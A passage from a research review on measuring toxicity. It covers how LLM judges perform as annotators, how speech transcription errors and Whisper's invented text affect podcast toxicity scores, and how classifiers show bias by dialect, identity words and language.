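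In the main collection, the random forest picked out 1,874 conversations, or 1.5%, for review. Two of the researchers read them in about 16 hours and changed 169 labels. In 155 of those cases, Ministral had missed toxicity. The number of conversations labeled toxic rose from 805 to 946, or 0.76% of the collection.

Finally, they checked conversations that the random forest had not picked out. They randomly drew 4,800 that Ministral had labelled harmless and 200 that it had labelled toxic. They found that four of the 4,800 were toxic and seven of the 200 were harmless.

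Four errors in the 4,800 conversations checked imply about 100 missed toxic conversations among all 122,000 or so unflagged conversations, with a 95% range of roughly 28 to 260. Allowing for these and for about 27 false alarms would raise the toxic share from 0.76% to about 0.82%, and probably to no more than 0.95%. No such estimate was possible for the podcast study, because nobody had read its unflagged segments. The corrected share is also more informative than the 99.90% overall accuracy that Rahman and colleagues report, since labeling every conversation harmless would be correct more than 99% of the time.

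The reviewers could see Ministral's label and explanation when they read the conversations that the random forest had picked out, and they followed the same procedure for the 5,000. This may have made them more likely to agree with the model on borderline cases, which would weaken the check.

Training a classifier on developers' language was not enough to match this result. Rahman and colleagues also ran ToxiShield, a BERT-based classifier built for software engineering, on the 5,000 conversations. Its F1 for toxic conversations was 0.148. That score and its overall accuracy imply that it flagged about 720 conversations, of which about 70 were toxic. It often flagged a conversation because of an isolated expression of frustration, regardless of the surrounding discussion. The comparison favors Ministral because the random forest had already removed the conversations it was most likely to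 get wrong, but about 650 false alarms is a poor result in any case.

The researchers gave Ministral a definition written for GitHub and the whole conversation. Just as important, they started with human labels from GitHub, used them to choose the model, and kept looking for errors after it performed well. A podcast researcher could copy the procedure but would have to label podcast transcripts first.

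### LLM judges as annotators

Tests from 2026 give little support for replacing human checks with a larger LLM judge than Ministral. Nemotron-3-Super, which has about eight times as many parameters as Ministral, correctly labelled all 696 harmless conversations in the older GitHub data but missed half of the 202 toxic ones.

Most judges made the opposite mistake on mental health stigma. Baes and colleagues gave the 470 excerpts to four models, first with only a short instruction and then with a definition, examples and the human annotators' rules for difficult cases. The true share of stigmatising excerpts was 18.5%.

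| Model and prompt | Flagged share | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short instruction | 57% | 28% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5, full rules | 43% | 33% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, short instruction | 35% | 39% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, full rules | 29% | 36% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, short instruction | 24% | 27% | 35% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, full rules | 29% | 31% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, short instruction | 39% | 31% | 66% |
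| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full rules | 17% | 40% | 36% |

With the full rules, the share of excerpts Claude flagged was almost exactly right, but only because it flagged 47 harmless excerpts and missed 56 stigmatising ones, and these errors happened to nearly cancel out. Checking only the share would not have revealed them. In a collection with less stigma, the false alarms would outnumber the misses and the estimate would be too high.

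Claude's errors also varied by condition. Averaged over the prompts, it overestimated stigma by 23 percentage points for schizophrenia and by 6 for alcoholism. Its labels would therefore probably exaggerate the difference between the two conditions. These figures are uncertain because there were about 80 excerpts per condition.

Some of these errors occur more because stigma is hard to judge than because the models are weak. Before discussion, the specialists agreed in only 66% of cases on whether stigma was present. The judges were wrong on 24% of the excerpts that the annotators had found easy and 51% of those they had found hard. Newer models may do better on the easy excerpts, but the researchers first have to decide what counts as stigma in the hard ones.

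A detailed prompt can record such decisions. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to rate politicians' tweets from 0 to 3. Its prompt defines criticism of policies or parties as civil as long as it avoids insults, contempt and attacks on legitimacy, so the study doesn't rely on Jigsaw's definition of toxicity to measure incivility. The paper also names the exact version of the model. A detailed prompt does not guarantee that the model follows it, however. In the stigma test, the full rules made Claude more cautious and DeepSeek less cautious.

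LLM judges can also overestimate hostility towards immigrants. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared human and LLM labels on TikTok comments and found that the LLMs flagged too many as anti-immigrant, partly because they read implied references into very short comments. An expert relabelled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd workers' labels, and the expert's labels supported the finding.

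Agreement between two models is not a reliable sign that a label is correct. Rahman and colleagues ran a second model, Qwen, on the 898 older GitHub conversations. It disagreed with Ministral about 87 of them, but Ministral was wrong in only four of those cases. In Ministral's other 74 errors, both models gave the same wrong label. Ministral's stated confidence was little better at identifying its errors, since the best cutoff caught only 14% of them. These results also cast some doubt on the Polish misogyny labels, because the expert corrected only comments on which the two models disagreed.

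LLM judges therefore still need a validation sample, but they can make it cheaper to collect one. *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (2026) studies six forms of hostility that are rare in ordinary posts. It used GPT-5 to search a large sample for likely examples and likely non-examples of each. Two trained annotators then labelled 100 of each without seeing GPT-5's labels. They agreed reasonably well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.64), and the study used the final labels to compare five smaller models. Hostile posts are much more common in this sample than on the platforms, so estimating a rate from it would require weighting each labelled post to account for its chance of selection.

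## Experiments with speech: what a transcript adds and loses

In these comparisons, the annotators and the classifiers worked from the same written text. A podcast is audio, so anyone who checks its classifier scores by reading the transcript will miss whatever transcription removed or added.

### From a voice to a score

Suppose a radio host reads out a message that a listener sent to her guest, a nurse. The host puts on a sneering voice to read it: "You're a stupid cow and nobody wants to hear you." She then says in her own voice that whoever sent it should be ashamed.

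Speech recognition software transcribes the words but loses the sneer, as it would lose laughter or an ironic tone. The next program splits the transcript into sentences, which separates the message from the condemnation. Speaker-identification software correctly attributes the message to the host, since the voice is hers. The classifier then scores the insulting sentence alone and gives it the same score as if the host had said it to the nurse and meant it. A longer chunk would include the condemnation, but classifiers often flag quoted abuse anyway.

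Speech recognition software also drops and adds words. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, examined six commercial services as they stood in October 2023. Most dropped half-finished words and fillers such as "um", while Amazon's kept both. OpenAI's Whisper sometimes dropped repeated words. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found in *Careless Whisper* that it can also get stuck in a loop and repeat words that the speaker said once. These missing and added repetitions could affect the results of the Kharagpur podcast study, which used Whisper transcripts and reported that toxic segments repeat more words.

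How researchers divide the audio can greatly affect a transcript's accuracy. The standard measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 downloadable speech recognisers on role-played customer calls. The word error rate of Whisper's large-v3 model was 10.7% when people had marked where to cut the audio and 42.9% when the audio was in fixed 30-second pieces. The larger of two Qwen3-ASR models from Alibaba stayed between 7.4% and 8.3% across all the cutting methods tested. Podcast researchers may not use fixed cuts, but they need to report how they divided the audio as well as which recogniser they ran.

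Short replies are especially difficult for speech recognisers. In *CARB* (2026), a test of recognisers on answers to questions, word error rates for one-word answers ranged from 34% to 68%. Giving the models the preceding context reduced errors overall but also made them "correct" some answers that needed no correction. In an interview, a one-word reply may be the only sign of whether a guest accepts or rejects a hateful remark.

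Identifying speakers adds further errors. Rizwan and colleagues, who ran the Kharagpur study, put the accuracy of their speaker-identification software at over 90%, which they considered sufficient because they were studying conversations and not individual speakers. Someone comparing hosts with guests would need to check the software's accuracy more carefully. Rizwan and colleagues also removed passages in which people spoke at the same time, because overlapping speech causes errors in speaker identification. People often interrupt each other when they argue, so this step may have removed some of the most heated moments.

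### Giving the classifier the sound

Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, tested whether a classifier makes fewer mistakes when it receives the audio as well as the transcript. They used 1,954 English and Spanish clips, each two to eight seconds long, from MuTox, a public collection of speech in 30 languages labelled for toxicity.

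Three annotators per language listened to the clips. The labelling interface hid the transcript until they had decided whether a clip was toxic and whether it mentioned a group, such as women or Muslims. They then compared the transcript with the audio and found errors in 21% of cases.

All three annotators initially agreed about toxicity in only 66% of clips. After discussion, they still labelled 40 clips "cannot say" and failed to reach a consensus on another eight. Going back to the audio clarified many ambiguous clips, but even listeners still had trouble telling a speaker's own views from a quotation or a reading. In one clip, a speaker says that God will accept someone who stops being gay, and the annotators disagreed about whether this was the speaker's opinion or a report of what others say. Such cases were harder to judge because the clips were short.

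Bell and colleagues then compared four classifiers. They show the false positive rates in charts without giving exact figures.

| Classifier | Training | Input | False positive rate on clips that mention a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETOX | None (a list of offensive words) | Transcript | High, and higher than on other clips |
| Detoxify, multilingual version | Written comments | Transcript | Low, and lower than on other clips |
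| MuTox-ASR | Speech and text | Transcript | High, and higher than on other clips |
| MuTox | Speech and text | Transcript and audio | Low, and lower than on other clips |

Comparing MuTox-ASR with MuTox is the most informative, because they had the same training but only MuTox received audio during the test. MuTox-ASR flagged harmless clips more often if they mentioned women, while MuTox flagged them less often. MuTox had no false positives on clips that mentioned Muslims. Both models had higher false positive rates on clips that mentioned Black people, and higher still on those that mentioned white people, but the audio reduced both increases.

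Bell and colleagues also ran the three transcript-based classifiers on corrected transcripts. The classifiers' F1 scores improved slightly, but their false positive rates on clips that mentioned groups barely changed. The bias therefore came mainly from the classifiers rather than from transcription errors. A classifier that has learned to associate the word "gay" with abuse can wrongly flag a clip containing that word even when the transcript is perfect.

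This second result is stronger because only the transcripts changed. The benefit of audio is less certain. MuTox-ASR was trained on speech and then tested without it, which may have made it unusually dependent on words that name groups. Detoxify, which never used audio, also had a low false positive rate. MuTox had the lowest F1 of the four, and since its precision was higher than MuTox-ASR's, it must have missed more toxic clips. A classifier that flags fewer clips will usually raise fewer false alarms. Comparing the two models at the same recall would show more clearly how much the audio helps.

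Neither MuTox nor Detoxify flagged any of the 48 clips that the annotators could not settle, and it isn't clear that flagging such a clip would be a mistake. Bell and colleagues call their work exploratory and report no significance tests.

### Errors by dialect and accent

Transcription errors can still affect a toxicity count, and recognisers make more of them for some speakers than for others. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, recount a 2020 study of five commercial systems. The word error rate was roughly twice as high for speakers of African American English, even when they said the same words as other speakers. Beck and colleagues' results show a smaller gap in newer systems. These are some of their word error rates, with automatic cuts at pauses:

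| Accent | Average of 12 recognisers | Whisper large-v3 | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 6.2% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| General American | 7.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| Southern American | 8.8% | 12.1% | 6.4% |
| African American | 10.1% | 15.3% | 7.2% |
| Scottish | 14.1% | 17.3% | 11.1% |
| Singaporean | 14.8% | 18.0% | 10.9% |

Qwen3-ASR makes about half as many errors as Whisper on African American speech, but its error rate there is still 44% higher than on general American speech. These figures are rough because the test included only ten African American speakers, nine of them women.

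Newer systems have not reliably closed such gaps. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets. In each dataset, they compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank significantly over time in only two datasets. Choosing the worst accent makes the gaps larger than a typical speaker would experience, but it doesn't explain why they persisted.

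Mojarad and Tang studied two features of African American English in 10,036 recorded utterances: dropping a final consonant, as in "tes'" for "test", and leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy". Larger or better-trained models made fewer errors overall, but the errors caused by these features did not consistently decrease.

Word error rate counts all words equally, but a toxicity score can depend on a single insult. Suppose a classifier would flag 70% of toxic sentences in a perfect transcript, and the chance of losing the crucial word equals Whisper's word error rate. Recall would fall to about 63% for general American speakers and 59% for African American speakers. If 1% of sentences are toxic, that difference between the groups changes the flagged share by only 0.04 percentage points. But if the recogniser inserted an insult into one in 200 harmless sentences, the flagged share could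 rise by about half a point.

Beck and colleagues' test can't show how often either happens, because they discouraged their speakers from swearing. Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022), in *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*, looked for swearing that transcription systems had added to about 7,000 videos from children's YouTube channels. They found transcripts in which "crab" had become "crap" and "brave" had become "rape". On the channel Ryan's World, they counted 383 highly inappropriate words in Amazon's transcripts and nine in Google's. A toxicity classifier could therefore give the same channel very different results depending on which system transcribed it. Those systems are several years old, and songs and toy noises are probably harder to transcribe than a studio conversation.

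Researchers can check transcription accuracy on their own material with fairly little work. *Conspiracy theories and where to find them on TikTok* (2024) compared Whisper's output with hand transcripts of about 100 videos and found a median word error rate of about 15%. A similar check before toxicity scoring could also count the insults that transcription missed or added.

### Passages that nobody said

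Whisper can also invent whole sentences. In April and May 2023, Koenecke and colleagues ran it twice on 13,140 recordings, each about a sentence long, of Americans with and without aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury. They looked for passages that differed between the two runs and compared them with human transcripts. Whisper invented text in about 1.4% of its transcripts. One speaker described calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller".

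Of the transcripts with invented text, 19% contained invented violence, sexual innuendo or demographic stereotypes, or roughly one in 400 of all recordings. If a podcast had the same rate and 1% of its sentences were truly toxic, these inventions could inflate the measured toxic share by about a quarter, assuming the classifier flagged them all. The study probably undercounted inventions, because it would have missed any that were identical in both runs.

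Transcripts contained invented text more often when the recordings had longer stretches without speech. This happened in 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia, who pause more, and 1.2% of the others. A similar difference between podcast hosts could distort a comparison of their scores.

By December 2023, Whisper still invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings on which it had done so before. Koenecke and colleagues ran all 187 through five other companies' services, found no comparable inventions, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had selected these recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison could not reveal recordings on which only its competitors failed.

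More recent tests show that other recognisers also produce text when no one is speaking. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR and two other systems did so for 25–29% of noise recordings without speech. Whisper's downloadable large-v3 model still has this fault. In a 2025 study, it produced text for 40.3% of clips without speech, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 87% on another set of such clips, and a drop to 27% after the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity.

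These rates do not apply to a whole podcast, which is mostly speech. The text that Whisper produces for silence or noise is also usually harmless, such as thanks, subtitle phrases and applause markers, so it would slightly lower the flagged share by adding to the total number of sentences. Removing music and silence before transcription should prevent much of this text.

### The missing test on podcasts

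Five searches of the preprint server arXiv and a general web search found no study that validated a toxicity classifier by having people listen to random podcast passages and label them. The arXiv searches covered podcasts, radio and cable news, TikTok and YouTube, manosphere videos, and game voice chat. Such a study may still exist, particularly in a communication journal that these searches would have missed.

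Rizwan and colleagues came closest for podcasts, but their annotators read the flagged segments without hearing them. Like Perspective, they could not hear a joking tone, and they might have accepted an insult that Whisper had added in error. The 86% precision therefore applies to the transcripts and could differ for what people said. Hede and colleagues' counts of uncivil turns on television news also came from reading transcripts.

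Researchers have tested toxicity models on voice chat, but these models process the sound directly. *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment* (2024) used human labels for its English test recordings. Its training labels came from a text classifier run on transcripts, so the model could learn that classifier's mistakes. *ToxicTone* (2025), a collection of Mandarin speech labelled for toxic tone, also relied on a text classifier, which reduced 770,000 clips to 52,000 before people labelled any. The annotators would therefore rarely have heard a clip with harmless words and a hostile tone.

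There is more evidence on typed game chat, although it involves no transcription. In *ToxBuster*, Yang, Maricar and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on 194,000 labelled lines of chat from two Ubisoft games. It found 84% of toxic chat, compared with about 27% for the best existing system. Some of the improvement came from giving the classifier earlier messages and other information about the chat. A classifier that scores podcast sentences one at a time doesn't have this context.

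*Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026) used a language model to label 20 million messages from the streaming site Twitch and reported that 2.4% were toxic. Three researchers checked 100 messages, half of which the model had labeled toxic, and agreed with the model about as well as with each other. But the 50 messages labeled harmless are too few to show how much toxicity the model missed.

Bell and colleagues recommend that annotators judge speech mainly from the audio. A podcast study could have one group label a random set of passages by listening and another label the same passages from transcripts, with both using the same definition of toxicity. The difference between the two groups' labels would show how much the transcript changes the result, and comparing the readers' labels with the classifier's scores would show how many errors the classifier adds.

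## Bias audits: dialect, identity words and language

Toxicity classifiers, like speech recognisers, make more mistakes with some groups of people than with others, even on text that people typed themselves. Researchers look for this problem with bias audits. Some audits give the classifier matched sentences that differ only in dialect, language or the group they mention, and others use texts that different groups of people wrote.

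If a classifier flags 20% of one group's posts and 10% of another's, the classifier may be wrong, or the first group may really write toxic posts twice as often. To find out, a researcher needs human labels for both groups to compare false positive rates and recall. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a critical survey of research on bias, points out that studies of African American English use "racial bias" to mean different things. Some of the best-known figures are differences in scores between groups, not in error rates.

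Comparing matched sentences avoids part of this difficulty. If two sentences mean the same thing and neither is toxic, a classifier that flags only one of them is wrong. But a rewritten sentence may be ruder than the original, or unnatural to speakers of the dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), an audit of six language models, limited the second risk by testing only on examples that annotators found natural.

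### African American English on Twitter

African American English is a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, common among Black Americans but not unique to them. Two studies from 2019 led to most later work on how classifiers treat it.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, both labelled by crowd workers. They estimated each tweet's dialect with an existing model, built from 60 million tweets and census data for the places they came from. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely the workers were to label it offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the smaller collection) or abusive (0.35 in the larger).

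The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and compared each classifier's errors on held-out tweets in the two dialects. They call English typical of areas with mostly white residents "White-aligned."

| Training collection and error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller: wrongly classified as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Smaller: wrongly classified as harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
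| Larger: wrongly classified as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Larger: wrongly classified as harmless | 4.2% | 30.5% |

Some of the 30.5% are spam, which had its own label in the larger collection. Otherwise, both kinds of error skew the results in the same direction, with more flags for African American English and fewer for white-aligned English.

Overall accuracy does not reveal this bias. The classifier trained on the smaller collection was right about 94.3% of the African American English tweets but only 87.5% of the white-aligned ones. Workers had labeled most tweets in that collection offensive, so a classifier that flagged nearly everything in one dialect could still score well.

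The actual false positive rates may be even higher, because the same workers labeled the training and test data, so the test labels share any bias in the training labels.

Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on unlabelled tweets. The first classifier gave "offensive" an average probability of 38.7% for tweets in African American English and 18.5% for those in white-aligned English. For tweets by users who had stated their race, the averages were 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for white users. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) still repeats the resulting claim that tweets in African American English or by African Americans are up to twice as likely to be called offensive. That ratio compares average scores, so it shows bias only if tweets in both dialects are equally toxic on average, which Sap and colleagues openly assume.

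The other 2019 study, *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber), covers more training data but reports no error rates. Davidson and colleagues trained simple word-based classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets. They ran them on samples from 1.1 million tweets by users who mostly wrote African American English and 14.5 million by users who mostly wrote white-aligned English. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifiers assigned a negative label, such as sexism or harassment, significantly more often to tweets from the first group. The largest gap was for offensive language, a label given to 17.3% of the first group's tweets and 6.5% of the second's. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that, without human labels for these tweets, they cannot rule out a real difference in content.

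### Dialect or word choice

Both studies inferred dialect from words. If the dialect model relies on some of the same words as the toxicity classifier, the audit will find a gap whatever else the tweets contain. Tweets by users who stated their race avoid this problem, and they still showed a gap, though a smaller one.

Davidson and colleagues tested the role of vocabulary by comparing only tweets that shared a word. One such word was the variant of a racial slur that ends in "-a", which many Black Americans use in a friendly or neutral way. It appeared in 2.25% of the African American English tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. Among tweets with this word, most of the gaps between the dialects shrank and some reversed. One classifier flagged more than 99% of these tweets in both dialects, based on the sum of the published rates for "hateful" and "abusive".

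Giving the word the same score for every speaker would still produce unequal errors. If Black users mostly mean the word innocuously, most of their flagged tweets are false alarms, and they use the word fifteen times as often. Fair treatment would require different scores for the same word, which a classifier can't give without information about the speaker and the conversation.

The other test word was "bitch", and the two words together appear in at most 4% of the African American English tweets. The same classifier flagged about 29% of tweets in that dialect and 14% of the white-aligned ones, so these words could explain at most about a quarter of the gap. Other swear words probably explain some of the rest. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, trained a stronger classifier on the larger of the two collections above. It flagged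 65% of harmless tweets that contained swear words, compared with 17% of harmless tweets in African American English.

*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough attempt to separate dialect from other causes of high toxicity scores. The researchers counted African American English expressions, taken from a published dictionary, in tweets, YouTube captions and two sets of spoken interviews. They controlled for grammar and the types of words used, and compared utterances with similar meanings. Texts with more of these expressions still tended to get higher toxicity scores, though the effect was weaker in the interviews than online. Some of their example sentences show how the classifiers differ. One of the classifiers, Detoxify's "Unbiased" model, is meant to react less to identity words.

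| Sentence | Perspective | Detoxify | Detoxify "unbiased" |
|---|---|---|---|
| I can't forget you | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Cant fuhgit you | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| You're white | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| You're black | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

"Cant fuhgit you" contains no swear word, so swearing can't be the whole explanation. But any odd spelling might have the same effect, and a speech recogniser would probably write "forget". Transcription may therefore remove the spelling bias from podcast scores, but not the bias from vocabulary and grammar.

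### Who labels the text and what they know

Sap and colleagues also tested whether labels depend on what annotators know about the author. Separate groups of crowd workers rated 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text, another also saw the likely dialect, and a third had instructions to consider the author's likely race. These are the results for tweets in African American English:

| Information given | "Could be offensive to anyone" | "Offensive to you" |
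|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the reductions were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. The words were the same throughout, so at least part of the association between dialect and toxicity comes from the labelling. The experiment doesn't show which labels were right. Three quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues note that some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of attempted remedies, warns that such prompts can also bring out annotators' own biases.

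Annotators' ratings are also linked to their beliefs, though the link is weaker for dialect. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their views. People who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to call anti-Black posts racist (a correlation of −0.57). They were also slightly more likely to call posts in African American English racist (a correlation of 0.09, or less than 1% of the variation in ratings). In a second study, with 571 posts that could also contain swearing or slurs, conservative raters found African American English somewhat more offensive than liberal raters did.

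Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found these posts, which the researchers had not expected. Hiring more Black annotators may therefore not be enough to remove the bias. Knowledge of the dialect could matter more, and many annotators probably lack it. Davidson and colleagues report that 48% of the workers who labelled the larger collection were in Venezuela.

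*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites a study by Gold and Zesch in which women were more likely than men to label posts about gender as sexist. A classifier's count of misogynistic posts can therefore depend on the mix of men and women who labelled its training data.

### Attempts to reduce the dialect gap

One approach keeps the same labels but changes how the classifier is trained. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) used adversarial training, which penalises a classifier for relying on signs of dialect. Zhou and colleagues describe the gains in fairness as small, and their own experiments with other training methods were not much more encouraging.

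| Method | False positive rate on African American English | Flagged share, African American authors | Flagged share, white authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Training that discounts dialect | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Training only on the hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Correcting the labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

The last two columns come from 12,000 tweets whose authors had stated their race. Training on the hardest examples reduced false positives but left African American authors 1.8 times as likely to be flagged, up from 1.7 with no correction. Correcting the labels lowered the ratio to 1.5. Nobody had labelled these tweets for toxicity, so the ratio that a perfect classifier would produce is unknown.

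To correct toxicity labels, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3, an early large language model, to rewrite tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If a classifier labeled the rewritten version harmless, they changed the original's label from toxic to harmless. They changed the labels of 954 of 8,260 tweets this way. Three of the researchers reviewed 50 of the relabeled tweets and agreed with 84% of the changes on average. They warn against using the method in practice, because GPT-3's training data probably included little African American English and the model could itself add toxic language. Relabeling by people who know the dialect would be sounder.

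Their results suggest that bad labels are a bigger obstacle than the training method. They also show how hard it is to judge a correction when the test labels have the same bias. The classifier trained on corrected labels had a slightly lower F1 on the original test set (91.6% against 92.3%), but some of its apparent mistakes may have been improvements.

### Newer classifiers and LLM judges

More recent audits show that the problem persists, but few of them measure errors. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested the most widely used Detoxify model and found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard American English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high. A ratio of averages can be large even when both averages are tiny, so these figures don't show how many harmless posts would score above a threshold.

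Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) report the most favourable result for LLM judges in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*. They converted statements that people had rated for toxicity into 60 language varieties, mostly with software, and had three small language models score them. Within each language, the models' accuracy on dialects differed from their accuracy on the standard variety by only about four percentage points on average.

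This is weak evidence of fairness. The models matched the human ratings only 49% of the time, so they were about equally unreliable on every variety. The comparison also uses accuracy, which was higher for African American English in the 2019 study even though the classifier flagged almost half of the inoffensive tweets. Software that rewrites standard English by rule is unlikely to produce the slang and reclaimed words that cause many false alarms.

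Audits of larger models have found dialect bias in related tasks. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The models' scores matched human preferences about 4% less often on African American English, and were often higher for the mainstream version of a text. The six models in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tended to continue a passage in standard English even when it began in the dialect, especially after constructions such as "ain't nobody". Although neither study tested toxicity judgments, both give reason to test an LLM judge on the dialects it will be used to score.

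### Identity words

According to Davidson and colleagues, Lucas Dixon and others at Jigsaw reported in 2018 that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" because of the skewed training data described earlier. Dixon's team measured this by putting 50 words for social groups into the same hateful and harmless template sentences. Since every word appears in the same contexts, any difference in scores between words must come from the classifier.

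Jigsaw tried to rebalance the training data and, as Hartmann and colleagues note, later ran a public competition on the problem. The results are mixed. In the table of example sentences, the "unbiased" Detoxify model gives "You're white" a much lower score than the original model does but hardly changes the score for "You're black", so the gap between the two grows from 0.10 to 0.64. A single pair is weak evidence, though, and in the speech clips described earlier, another Detoxify model raised fewer false alarms when a clip mentioned a group. Zhou and colleagues' classifier also flagged only about 10% of harmless tweets containing ordinary identity words, a much lower rate than for harmless tweets containing swearing.

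Hartmann and colleagues cite studies, one of them about drag queens, in which Perspective disproportionately flagged LGBTQ content and slurs that a group has reclaimed for itself. Training data offers little help in teaching a classifier when such slurs are harmless. The percentages that Zhou and colleagues report imply that only 14 of the 553 test tweets with slurs or similar terms were labeled harmless, and the classifier flagged 12 of those 14. If the training tweets were similar, it had almost no examples of friendly use to learn from.

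Misogyny classifiers react to words for women in much the same way. Attanasio and colleagues found that "girls" was among the words plain BERT relied on most excessively in the English data, along with insults and swear words. On template sentences by Nozza and others, BERT ranked a hateful sentence above a harmless one containing the same word for women about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The improved model, which ManoWhisper uses, scored 80%.

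That improvement did not carry over to Italian, where the figure rose only from 47% to 49%, no better than guessing. The improved model had an F1 of about 85% for misogynistic tweets in the ordinary Italian test set, so a high score on tweets did not mean that it could tell hateful from harmless sentences about women.

An alternative method reduces a classifier's reliance on a fixed list of identity words, so it protects only the groups that someone thought to include. It reached 78% on the English templates. When Attanasio and colleagues removed "woman" and "women" from the list, it reached only 69%, which was worse than plain BERT.

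### German, Hindi and other languages

Perspective's scores also differ between languages. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024) scored about 2.7 million randomly collected tweets from 11 European countries. The median score was 0.075 in Austria, Germany and Switzerland and 0.023 in the other countries. That gap could reflect what people were tweeting about, so the researchers also compared the scores of tweets with those of their translations.

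One audit machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English. Perspective typically scored the German originals 0.085 higher than the translations, while Italian tweets scored about the same as their translations. At a threshold of 0.7, Perspective flagged roughly ten times as many tweets in German as in English.

Even if translation software toned down insults in the English versions, that would be unlikely to explain the whole gap. Nogara and colleagues got similar results when they started from Italian tweets and translated them into German and English. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English summaries of the same articles, and few encyclopedia entries contain insults that could be toned down. Ten exact score values accounted for more than 10% of the results for tweets from the German-speaking countries, which suggests a fault in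 the model.

Without human labels, the study can't show how many German texts were wrongly flagged. But its results cast doubt on comparisons between countries. Nogara and colleagues point to earlier work that used Perspective and found German messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory more toxic than English ones. At least part of that difference may come from the classifier.

In other languages, scores can be too low instead. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ghosh and others in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. At any usual threshold, a count would include the English insult and omit the Hindi one. One word can't establish how Perspective performs on Hindi in general, but together with the German results, it rules out using a single threshold for a multilingual study.

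### Hate that goes unflagged

Classifiers that too readily flag the way minorities speak can also miss attacks on them. Hartmann and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found underdetection of hate against marginalised groups. Gaps in training data are one cause. Davidson and colleagues trained two classifiers that labelled at most 0.3% of tweets as racist in either dialect. Most of the racist examples in the training data for these two were anti-Muslim, which gave the classifiers little basis for detecting anti-Black racism.

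Coded language can also mislead classifiers. According to Nogara and colleagues, Mihaljević and Steffen found that rewriting German messages with well-known antisemitic codes substantially lowered their Perspective scores. Perspective otherwise tends to score German text too high. Zhou and colleagues tested their classifiers on 3,000 sentences written so that the toxic ones, such as a claim that French people smell, contained hardly any swear words. None of the classifiers did well, including those trained to rely less on swearing.

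Labels can also contribute, since annotators with racist beliefs tend to overlook anti-Black content. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on a racist beliefs scale and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers call this part of their work a pilot study. Both correlations are low, so Perspective's scores were a poor guide to how racist either group found the posts.

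## Studies of filtering: what happens when the scores select AI training data

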